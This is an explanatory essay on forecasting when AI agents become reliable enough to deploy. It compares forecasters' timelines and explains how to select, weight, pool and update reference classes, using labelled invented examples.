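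In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. By an agent he meant something you would hire like an employee or an intern. He thought the products of the time fell short because, among other things, they couldn't use a computer well or remember what someone had told them. When Patel asked why such agents would take ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy cited about 15 years of watching predictions about AI turn out right or wrong, and said "it just feels like a decade to me". His work on driverless cars reinforced that feeling, but he didn't calculate the ten years from how driverless cars had progressed.

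Karpathy's change of mind about coding has since gone further. 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that he had almost stopped writing code by hand by March 2026 and joined Anthropic in May. 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂，全世界只有5000人知道它有多恐怖* summarises an October post in which he described agents finishing, from a single instruction, projects that used to take people weeks or months. He added that AI is strongest where the work is digital, easy to check and worth a lot of money.

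He gave no new date in these statements for an agent that could be hired like an employee, so he may still expect that to take until about 2035. But coding no longer supports his forecast of slow progress. Lee's comparison predates all of this.

### Extrapolating AI's own record

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies mainly on trends within AI. Its argument depends on the assumptions that measured progress has been regular, that some level on the measure corresponds to the event being forecast, and that nothing will slow the trend before AI reaches that level.

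The weakest part of the forecast has been the link between the measure and the event it is used to predict. The group used METR's time horizons to forecast an "automated coder", meaning AI so good that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would be enough.

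They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, uplift minus one is 0.5. If that doubles every six months, it reaches 4 after 18 months, and engineers then work five times as fast as they would without AI. Uplift is closer to the event being forecast, but a forecaster still has to decide how much uplift would make the engineers dispensable.

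In the group's November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all six authors think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7 times, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the same calculation gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4 for AI alone.

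Several extrapolations give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. They are only partly independent, because many of them use recent data from Anthropic or what staff say about their own productivity. The February date comes from the group's older model, restricted to the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. Three months earlier, the chance of that speed-up was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the model, so the date depends on a small and unusual share of the model's runs. Requiring the runs to also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May gives a later date.

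### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies although both transformed society. They argue that such technologies change the economy only as fast as people and organisations adapt to them, and that AI will be no different. Factories, for instance, had to change their layout before they got the full benefit of electric motors, and this took decades.

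This argument is about AI's effects, so slow progress in AI itself wouldn't confirm it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns in a section heading that readers who were nudged towards the normal-technology view by disappointment with GPT-5 may not have understood that view.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but still think human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They regard this delay as a problem to work on, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer simulations. A forecaster therefore can't assume the delay will last as long as it did for electricity.

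Kapoor and colleagues also cite driverless cars as a technology that people resist even though it is safer than human drivers. Karpathy uses the same cars as an example of how hard it is to make the technology work. These two explanations for the delay lead to different forecasts. Better agents should shorten it if the technology is the cause, but might not help much if the cause is people's resistance.

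### What each forecast is about

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, the Google DeepMind researcher with the 2040 median.

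| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | October 2025 | An agent one would hire like an employee or intern | About ten years |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
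| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Kapoor and colleagues | November 2026 | AI transforms society | At the pace of human and organisational change |

Some of these forecasts could all come true. An AI company might replace its researchers with AI in 2027, and an accounts department elsewhere might still check every invoice in 2035. Even the forecast about white-collar work is about what AI will be able to do, not what employers will let it do. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) similarly argues that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

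The word "agent" also causes confusion. The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents one day before he came across Karpathy's interview. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a post named after the interview, Willison (2025) noticed that Karpathy was using a different definition. Claims about a "year of agents" and a "decade of agents" can both be true if they refer to different kinds of agent.

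Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives the same event a more than 50% chance.

### Comparing the past cases

Whether agents resemble driverless cars depends on which features of the cars caused the delay. The table compares the past cases on the features people most often dispute. Dictation and voice assistants have separate columns because a person reads dictated text before using it, while an assistant acts on what it hears.

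| Feature | Driverless taxi | Dictation | Voice assistant | Battery cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failure | Up to a death | A few seconds | Usually small | Usually small, but a fire at worst |
| Speed of feedback | Immediate, but serious crashes are rare | Immediate | Usually immediate | Quick in factory tests, years for wear |
| Retrying or checking | Can't undo a crash | The speaker reads the text and corrects it | The user repeats the request | The factory tests cells before sale |
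| Human fallback | Remote staff | Typing | The user does the task | None |
| Physical hardware | A car with costly sensors | An ordinary phone or computer | A phone or cheap speaker | Factories and materials |
| Regulation | Permits and recalls | Light | Light | Product safety rules |
| Reach of one improvement | Every car, but new cities need extra work | Every user, but unevenly across accents | Every user, but old commands may get worse | New cells only |

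People disagree most about the last row. If one improvement makes every copy of an AI system better at every task, progress in coding will soon appear in accounting and medicine as well. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) uses the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, as its main example. Researchers invented it for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

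Patel admits that the gains are uneven, since GPT-6 could solve a famous mathematical problem but couldn't work as a video editor. This matters to an employer because a general improvement may raise an agent's success at video editing from 20% to 60% without making it reliable enough to hire.

### Three agents with different precedents

The same features can be used to compare different kinds of agents. Consider one that writes software, one that answers customers and one that prescribes medicine:

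| Feature | Coding agent | Customer-service agent | Medical agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failure | Low until the code goes into use | A wrong refund or a lost customer | Up to a death |
| Speed of feedback | Seconds, from automatic tests | Minutes to weeks | Days to years |
| Retrying or checking | Many retries, then review | The customer can ask again, but some actions are hard to undo | Often too late to retry |
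| Human fallback | A programmer | Call-centre staff | A doctor |
| Physical hardware | None | None | Little |
| Regulation | Light for most software | Consumer law | Heavy |
| Reach of one improvement | Every copy, but each company's code differs | Every copy, but each firm has its own rules | Every copy, but a new version may need new evidence |
| Closest past case | Dictation | Voice assistant | Driverless taxi |

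A coding agent resembles dictation because its user can inspect a draft and throw it away. This helps explain how Karpathy could stop typing code while still directing the agents that wrote it. Automatic tests also catch many of a coding agent's errors before a person looks at the code, an advantage dictation lacked, and companies can use the same tests to train the next model. But if an agent can change a bank's payment system without review, its failures are expensive and hard to undo, and the driverless car is the better comparison.

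The customer-service agent is more like a voice assistant. It can complete simple requests and pass the rest to staff, so the share it handles can grow gradually. The staff are a better fallback than Siri's users had, but they can be overloaded. If an airline cancels flights and thousands of customers ask for exceptions at once, the agent may need help most when no staff are free. Waymo had this problem during the San Francisco power cut.

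Feedback may be even slower for the medical agent than for a car. Suppose regulators allow serious harm in at most one prescription in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule given earlier, the developer has to see about 30,000 prescriptions without serious harm. If the harm can take a year to appear, the test will last at least a year, even with a million patients. A developer who replaces the model every six months would never finish testing one before releasing the next, unless the regulator accepted evidence from older versions.

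The best reference class for an agent depends on its job as well as its field. An agent that drafts a doctor's notes is close to dictation software even though it works in medicine, and hospitals could adopt it many years before they let an agent prescribe. A forecaster who compares agents to driverless cars may be right about prescribing but wrong about notes.

The choice of reference class probably explains some of the public disagreement about AI timelines. Lifland and colleagues mostly use data on coding and AI research, where agents can retry and check their work. People who cite driverless cars tend to think of jobs where an agent can't retry or check its work.

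### Errors in both directions

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities, including Cotra's from January, have mostly been too slow. After Opus 4.6's result, she raised her year-end guess for AI's time horizon from 24 hours to over 100, which may prove too high. If METR's November figure of about a working week means 40 hours, reaching 100 hours would take nearly five more months at the recent pace.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many AI forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for when AI would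 solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but AI solved one in September 2026.

Company leaders erred the other way, by expecting progress too soon, though not by much. Todd says that events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025. He writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) that this might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes, and Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later.

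Forecasts about the economy did better. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. This supports Kapoor and colleagues, since abilities improved much faster than expected without a matching change in the economy. But spending on AI also beat forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Organisations were quicker to buy AI than many people expected, even if they haven't yet reorganised around it.

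The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a world in which AI takes over coding and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, newer data had raised this estimate to about 75%.

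At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought it would likely come in 2027. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but changes this large show how much a few new measurements can matter when the record is short.

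Patel's view changed just as quickly. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel credits the change largely to AI's success in mathematics. Erdil has access to the same public results but still has a median of 2040.

### Whether automated AI research has a precedent

People who expect very fast progress often argue that base rates don't apply to it. An AI system that does AI research can help build a better AI system, which then does more research, whereas a battery can't invent a better battery. If no earlier technology worked this way, there is no reference class for the progress that follows.

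Sceptics reply that people call most technologies unprecedented. Electricity and the internet were unlike anything before them, and organisations still took a long time to adapt. This is a good reason not to drop base rates just because something is new, since every reference class consists of things that were once new. But it doesn't show that this particular feedback will be weak.

Computer chips are a partial precedent. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, which led to rapid, fairly steady improvement without a sudden explosion. But the work still required human engineers, and their number limited the pace. AI that replaces the researchers would remove that limit, so the chip record is weak evidence about what would happen next.

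The strength of the feedback matters more than whether it is new. Suppose the first doubling of some ability takes time *T*, and each later doubling takes *q* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − *q*^*n*) / (1 − *q*).

With *T* at 3.6 months and no feedback (*q* = 1), ten doublings take 36 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (*q* = 0.9), they take 23 months. If each takes 10% longer because the easy discoveries come first (*q* = 1.1), they take 57 months. A forecaster with only a few noisy doublings to go on can't reliably tell these cases apart.

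The formula also gives an infinite number of doublings within 36 months when *q* = 0.9. That can't happen, so the feedback must weaken at some point, and Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about when. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that, over the next three years, better software could keep speeding up research through many orders of magnitude with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot.

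Patel uses mathematics as the reference class for automated research. AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel thinks AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does, because a lab mainly needs to know whether a new method works, while mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true. But this class has only one member, and Patel chose it after AI had already succeeded in it.

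The similarity is also in dispute. Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel quotes, objects that much of the work in AI research is defining a measure that a system can't game. Patel answers that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. That counts against the idea that agents can already do the whole job, but a lab could still gain a great deal from agents that improve measurable results, even if they write bad papers.

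Narayanan accepts part of the argument from novelty. He says the normal-technology framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance from AI improving itself. The dispute is then whether such a discontinuity is coming, and measurements of research speed can help settle it.

Even if automated research has no precedent, later steps may have one. A hospital that wants to use a much better model still has to satisfy regulators and train its staff, and there are many records of how long this takes. Those records would stop being useful only if AI became capable enough to remove these obstacles, the assumption Kapoor and colleagues reject.

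### Separating the disagreements

Two forecasters can find out what they disagree about by changing one assumption in a forecast at a time. The first row below uses the earlier estimate that the 99% time horizon needs about ten more doublings to reach 12 hours. Each later row changes one assumption.

| Source of disagreement | Assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | 99% success on checkable 12-hour tasks, doubling every 3.6 months | Late 2029 |
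| Definition | 50% success is enough | February 2026 |
| Data | Horizons in real work are 33 times shorter | Mid-2031 |
| Reference class | Progress returns to METR's older seven-month doubling time | Late 2032 |
| Reference class | Agents take as long as Waymo did to offer public rides, counting from ChatGPT's release | Late 2034 |
| Feedback | Each doubling is 10% quicker than the last | Late 2028 |
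| Feedback | Each doubling is 10% slower than the last | Late 2031 |

The two reference-class rows differ by two years, and choosing a starting point earlier or later than ChatGPT would also shift the second. The definition of the event matters even more here, because someone who requires a 50% success rate thinks it has already happened, and evidence about driverless cars won't change their view.

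The assumptions also interact. At a constant pace, the 33-fold gap in the data row adds 18 months to the forecast. If each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, the gap adds only about five months, because the five extra doublings come at the end, when progress is fastest. Someone who expects strong feedback from automated research can therefore accept Naam's figures on real work and barely change their forecast.

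## How to select, weight and test reference classes

Forecasters can guard against choosing only the cases that suit them by fixing their method before they know what answer it will give.

### A procedure for choosing cases

Here is one way to do it for an agent that processes invoices:

1. Fix the end event. "Reliable invoice agents" is too vague. "A firm with at least 100 employees pays most of its invoices without a person checking them" is an event that two people could agree had happened.
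2. Write the inclusion rules before looking up any waiting times. The rules might admit every system that took over a clerical task from people, worked in a public demonstration between 1980 and 2015, and could lose its user at least $50 with one mistake.
3. List every case that meets the rules, including failures and quiet successes. Driverless cars come to mind easily because their delays were in the news for years. Few people could say how long spam filters took to become dependable.
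4. Record when each case started and ended, and define both in the same way throughout. The start should match where agents are now, such as the first time a system got nine cases in ten right.
5. Keep unfinished cases in the list as censored, with the wait so far.
6. Build several classes from the list, for instance by the cost of a failure and by whether anyone can undo it.
7. Publish the forecast as probabilities with dates, and score it when the dates arrive.

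The second step is the hardest to follow honestly, because most forecasters already know roughly how long the famous cases took. It helps if one person writes the rules and another looks up the dates. If a rule turns out to be silly, for example because it includes toys, the forecaster can change it but should report the answer under both versions.

A thorough list of past cases takes less work than people expect. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes how Kalev Sepp, a former US special-forces officer, worked alone to compile a list of 53 past counterinsurgency campaigns to compare with the war in Iraq, in little more than 36 hours.

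The list also has to include cases that have since disappeared. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2021) used records of 21,808 American firms, and only 48% of firms were still in the data ten years later. A study of ten-year growth that included only firms that exist today would leave out about half of the firms that began the period.

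Scoring is more useful if the forecast has separate parts, some of which can be checked before the predicted date. Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" model estimated how much computing human-level AI would need, and when someone could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the first part has held up well, although AI is arriving faster than the model implied. Tom Davidson's later version had a median date of 2043, but John Crox could grade it in 2025 because its inputs included trends that people had measured since 2020.

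### What to do with unfinished cases

Suppose a forecaster's rules admit five technologies. These are invented:

| Case | Started | Reached deployable reliability | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2015 | 2017 | 2 years |
| B | 2012 | 2016 | 4 years |
| C | 2010 | 2019 | 9 years |
| D | 2023 | Not by 2026 | More than 3 years |
| E | 2021 | Not by 2026 | More than 5 years |

The simplest model assumes that every unfinished case has the same chance of finishing each year. The average wait is then the total years waited across all cases divided by the number that finished, which is 23 years divided by three, or 7.7 years. Half of cases finish within 0.69 times the average, or 5.3 years.

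If the forecaster drops D and E, the total falls to 15 years and the average to five. If the forecaster instead counts D and E as permanent failures, only three cases in five ever finish, so it takes much longer for half of all cases to do so:

| Treatment of D and E | Time for half of all cases to finish | Chance of finishing within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 3.5 years | 63% |
| Kept as censored | 5.3 years | 48% |
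| Counted as permanent failures | 9 years | 38% |

Dropping unfinished cases shortens the estimated time because slow cases are more likely to be unfinished. Counting them as failures lengthens it because some will still succeed.

How to treat a case depends on what happened to it. Argo AI closed in 2022, so it counts as a failure, as do the curriculum teams that gave up. A project that is still running is censored. The calculation assumes that D and E have the same prospects as any other unfinished case. If D ran out of funding and nobody has announced that it ended, 5.3 years is too optimistic.

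Even when analyzed correctly, five cases give only a very rough estimate of the average wait. Because only three of them finished, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 37 years.

A case can also have too short a track record to support the conclusion drawn from it. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, based on a single comparable port, Milford Haven in Wales. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven hadn't operated for long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker Sea Empress ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

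### Experiments with analogies

Green and Armstrong suspected that people who forecast by analogy tend to stop at the first analogy that supports what they already think. Their remedy, published in 2007, was to ask experts to list as many analogies as they could and rate each one's similarity to the new case from 0 to 10. The experts also said which possible outcome of the new case best matched how each analogy turned out. An administrator then followed a fixed rule and forecast the outcome matched to the highest-rated analogy.

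They tested this on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary and gave the experts three to six possible outcomes to choose from.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, experts with only one analogy | 38% |
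| Structured analogies, experts with two or more | 56% |
| The same, with direct experience of the closest analogy | 60% |

Structured analogies did better than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. In the eighth, the nurses' dispute, unaided experts were right 73% of the time and structured analogies 57%.

The fixed rule also mattered. After listing their analogies, the experts made their own forecasts, which were right 42% of the time. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies, the forecast was right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45%. Neither discussing the problem with colleagues nor long experience in managing conflicts helped.

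The 60% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on 23 forecasts and nobody randomly assigned experts to think of more analogies. Experts who can recall two similar disputes may know more about such disputes. If so, telling a less knowledgeable forecaster to list more cases wouldn't bring the same gain.

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) compared using one or a few analogies with using a whole class of them. In its first test, on private-equity investments, a reference class did better than a few analogies that the investor already knew. McKinsey Quarterly describes a similar experiment, in which a group at a private-equity firm forecast a median return of about 50% on a current investment. The group then listed similar investments and found that its forecast was more than double their average return. Because the investment was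 still under way, the comparison doesn't show which figure was right.

Their second test was about film revenues. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, give the design. Ordinary filmgoers read a short summary of each of 19 new films, covering the plot, the stars and other main features, and rated how similar it was to films already released. The forecast was the average revenue of the earlier films, weighted by similarity:

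forecast = Σ (similarity × revenue) / Σ similarity.

Suppose three earlier films took $20 million, $60 million and $200 million, and their similarity ratings are 8, 6 and 2. Weighting the revenues by similarity gives a forecast of $57.5 million, whereas a plain average would give $93 million. Across the 19 films, the weighted forecasts were on average twice as accurate as ones based on expert opinion and standard regression, and they were especially good at identifying films that would earn little. Studios seem to work very differently. The head of a large one told McKinsey Quarterly that they usually used one comparable film and had never used more than two.

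The two sets of experiments gave conflicting results on pooling. Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of combining all 210 analogies their experts supplied, and each scored 39% or 40%, worse than taking the closest analogy. A likely reason is that a conflict ends in one of a few distinct ways, so a poor analogy counts toward the wrong outcome. Revenues are numbers, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

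Forecasts of how long AI will take to become reliable enough to deploy also predict a number, which favours pooling. But filmgoers had many earlier films to compare and knew what films are like. Someone who rates how similar an invoice agent is to a driverless car has to guess which features matter.

### Combining three classes

Suppose a forecaster has sorted past technologies into three classes and wants to know when firms will let an AI agent pay invoices unchecked. Half of the technologies in the fast class reached a comparable point within two years, half of those in the medium class within five, and half of those in the slow class within twelve. The numbers in this example are invented.

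Waiting times often have a long tail on the late side, so the example uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. That curve has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each class, so about two-thirds of cases take between 0.55 and 1.8 times the median, or 2.7 to 9.1 years for the medium class.

The chance of deployment within *t* years, in a class with median *m*, is

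Φ(ln(*t*/*m*) / 0.6),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. For the medium class and three years, ln(3/5)/0.6 is −0.85. About 20% of a bell curve lies more than 0.85 standard deviations below the middle, so the chance is 20%. The same calculation gives 75% for the fast class and 1% for the slow one.

The forecaster now has to decide how much weight each class deserves. A post called *combining forecasts* does this for the question of whether a book would stay in the top three of a weekly ranking. The class with the most data was the least like the book in question, while a closer class had only two members. The post's rough method is to give each class a score out of ten for its size and similarity together, and then to take a weighted average. Scores of 6, 3 and 1 would give these weights:

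| Weights on fast, medium and slow | Chance within 3 years | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 32% | 5 years |
| 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 51% | 2.9 years |
| 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 | 14% | 8.3 years |

With equal weights, the chance within three years is (75% + 20% + 1%)/3, or 32%. Two forecasters who weight the same three classes differently can give 14% and 51%, with median dates more than five years apart.

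The forecast also depends on how the probabilities are averaged. A weighted average of probabilities makes sense if each weight is the chance that the class is the right one. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more influence to very low or very high probabilities. In this example, it lowers the equal-weight forecast from 32% to 17%.

Freitas-Groff faced a similar choice in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* when pooling reference classes for the risk that superhuman AI causes human extinction. One class was the arrival of a much more intelligent species, and the outcome was the share of other species it drove extinct. The weighted arithmetic mean of the estimates in this class was 6.69%, and the weighted geometric mean was 0.524%. Anyone who pools forecasts should choose the pooling method, like the inclusion rules, before seeing the result.

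### Updating when nothing happens

Two years pass, and no firm lets the agent pay invoices unchecked. This is evidence against the fast class, under which the probability of waiting this long was only 50%, compared with 94% under the medium class and nearly 100% under the slow class. The forecaster updates by multiplying each class's weight by the probability of this outcome under that class, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to one. If the three classes started with equal weights, the fast class's new weight is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.94 + 1.00), or about 0.2.

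| Years without deployment | Weight on fast | Weight on medium | Weight on slow | Chance in the next 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 34% |

The weights move towards the slower classes, but the chance of deployment in the next three years rises at first because two years of the wait have already passed. If the medium class is right, that chance has gone up from 20% to 47%. A forecaster who applied the new weights to the old three-year chances would wrongly get 23%.

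The chance of deployment by the end of year three also changes, from 32% at the start to 16% after two years.

Davidson used the same idea in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy on when AI might reach human-level general ability. The report sets out several rules for how the probability should change with each failed attempt, uses reference classes to choose between them, and then updates on the lack of success by 2020.

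This kind of update assumes that exactly one class is right, but agents could easily resemble the fast class in some ways and the slow class in others. A comment under *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a post about using several outside views, describes tests in which this assumption made the standard Bayesian method do worse than cruder methods. A version that allowed mixtures of models did better than all of them.

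### Objections to outside views

Kokotajlo argues that people should stop using the term "outside view". It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, and the evidence for the outside view comes from studies of that method. People now also use the term for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models by intuition, or feeling that a claim sounds too strange to be true. Kokotajlo guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and complains that people trust the other methods because of the original method's good reputation. He lists things people call outside views and things they call inside views, and one well-known model of AI timelines is on both lists.

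He recommends naming the method, for example by saying "I'm extending a seven-year trend" instead of "on the outside view", so that listeners know what to check. One reply is that most people already make their method clear, and that the word "the" does more harm because it suggests there is only one outside view. *Model Combination and Adjustment* had already recommended saying "an outside view" for this reason. Either habit would have helped in the disputes about agents, where "driverless cars took longer" could be meant as a base rate, a warning about overconfidence or a theory about rare situations.

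Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects that people would then call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting". He also proposed the rule given earlier for telling a reference class from an analogy. He thinks that in the experiments that favour outside views, the new case always comes from the same group as the old ones, as when students predict this year's Christmas shopping from last year's.

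The dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* shows how an argument over reference classes can stall. Plato argues that the dead return to life because waking follows sleep. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and stays out. Each has a reference class, but neither class helps settle which is better. If they argued about what happens inside a living body, they would at least have something to test. Engineers reason this way when they build something new. Before the first Moon landing, they had no earlier landing to learn from when working out which of many possible designs would get there.

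Under Yudkowsky's rule, driverless cars are only an analogy for an invoice agent, because the agent differs from every car more than one robotaxi differs from another. But he admits that reasoning about the inner workings of a poorly understood process is also very hard, and he would accept even a tentative conclusion only when the support is heavily on one side. By contrast, the economist Robin Hanson prefers to rely on ideas that have already proved useful for familiar things, because new theories about unfamiliar things are easy to invent.

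A forecast about agents can rely on direct measurement for some parts and on precedent for others. A firm can measure how often its agent misreads an invoice, and that measurement should count for more than any precedent. How long the firm's auditors will take to accept the agent is a much more familiar question, and past cases of new accounting software may be a fairly good guide to it.

The third worry is that averaging several bad classes can make a forecast seem more reliable than it is. If the forecaster in the example built all three classes only from technologies that eventually succeeded, all three are too optimistic, and so is their average. If 40% of comparable projects never succeed, the equal-weight chance should be 19% instead of 32%.

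Duplicate classes cause a different error. Suppose the slow class consists of driverless vehicles, and the forecaster splits it into taxis, trucks and buses. If all five classes then get equal weight, the chance of deployment within three years falls from 32% to 20%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new.

### The case for many weak classes

The post *Multitudinous outside views* argues that any single reference class may be badly wrong, and that a forecaster who looks at only one will not notice. It doesn't claim that averaging makes bad classes good. To estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live, for example, one could use the life expectancy of North Korean men, which the post gives as 68. One could also use his family, in which his father lived to 70, his grandfather to 82 and his brother to 46. A third class, dictators with nuclear weapons, has few members. The disagreement among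 these classes is a reason not to state a narrow range.

Freitas-Groff gives a similar reply to people who dismiss the exercise as reference class tennis. The estimates of extinction risk range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the class and the method. That range is too wide to settle the matter, but comparing the estimates shows which classes someone has to rely on to reach a high or a low number.

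The same is true of the invented forecast. No set of weights on these classes gives a probability above 75% for the next three years, and getting above 50% requires putting at least 55% of the weight on the fast class. Two people who disagree about the date can then discuss whether an invoice agent is like the technologies in that class, instead of trading examples.

### Weights earned in hindcasts

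Forecasters can also let past performance decide the weights, by hindcasting each class as researchers did with formulas for technology costs.

Theising and colleagues tested reference classes for forecasting company sales. For each firm, they found past firms that were similar on one measure, such as profit margin, and used the distribution of those firms' later growth as the forecast. They then checked where the firm's actual growth fell in that distribution. If a class is good, a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, half in the lower half, and so on. For forecasts one year ahead, the best method missed these shares by an average of only 0.17 percentage points.

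The best classes grouped firms by how their operating margins had changed over several years. Classes based on industry, which is how analysts usually choose comparable firms, did worst at one, three and five years. The most obvious kind of similarity was a poor guide, and it took a test to find that out. Reference classes such as "other AI products" or "other automation" might be just as poor a guide to agents.

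But Theising and colleagues could score each method on more than 100,000 past forecasts, and they required at least 20 cases in every class. With a handful of cases, earned weights jump around. Suppose the forecaster starts with equal weights on the fast, medium and slow classes, and then learns how long two similar agents took to reach unsupervised use:

| Evidence | Weight on fast | Weight on medium | Weight on slow |
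|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One agent took 6 years | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| A second took 2 years | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

One extra case has nearly ruled out the slow class. The arithmetic is correct if the three invented distributions are, but two cases are too few to justify that much confidence.

Economists have repeatedly found that simple averages of forecasts do better than sophisticated weighting, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle (*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, 2015). Estimated weights can be so noisy that they end up further from the best weights than equal weights are. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, adds that the possible gain from perfect weights is often too small to make up for the error in estimating them. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), two sets of weights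 have to be surprisingly different before a test can show which one forecasts better.

This research mostly combines forecasts that are each reasonable, so it doesn't support giving a class of toll collectors the same weight as a class of office software. For AI agents, a fair compromise is to throw out classes that fail badly in hindcasts, start the rest at equal weights, and adjust the weights slowly as cases accumulate.

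### Tests for a biased choice

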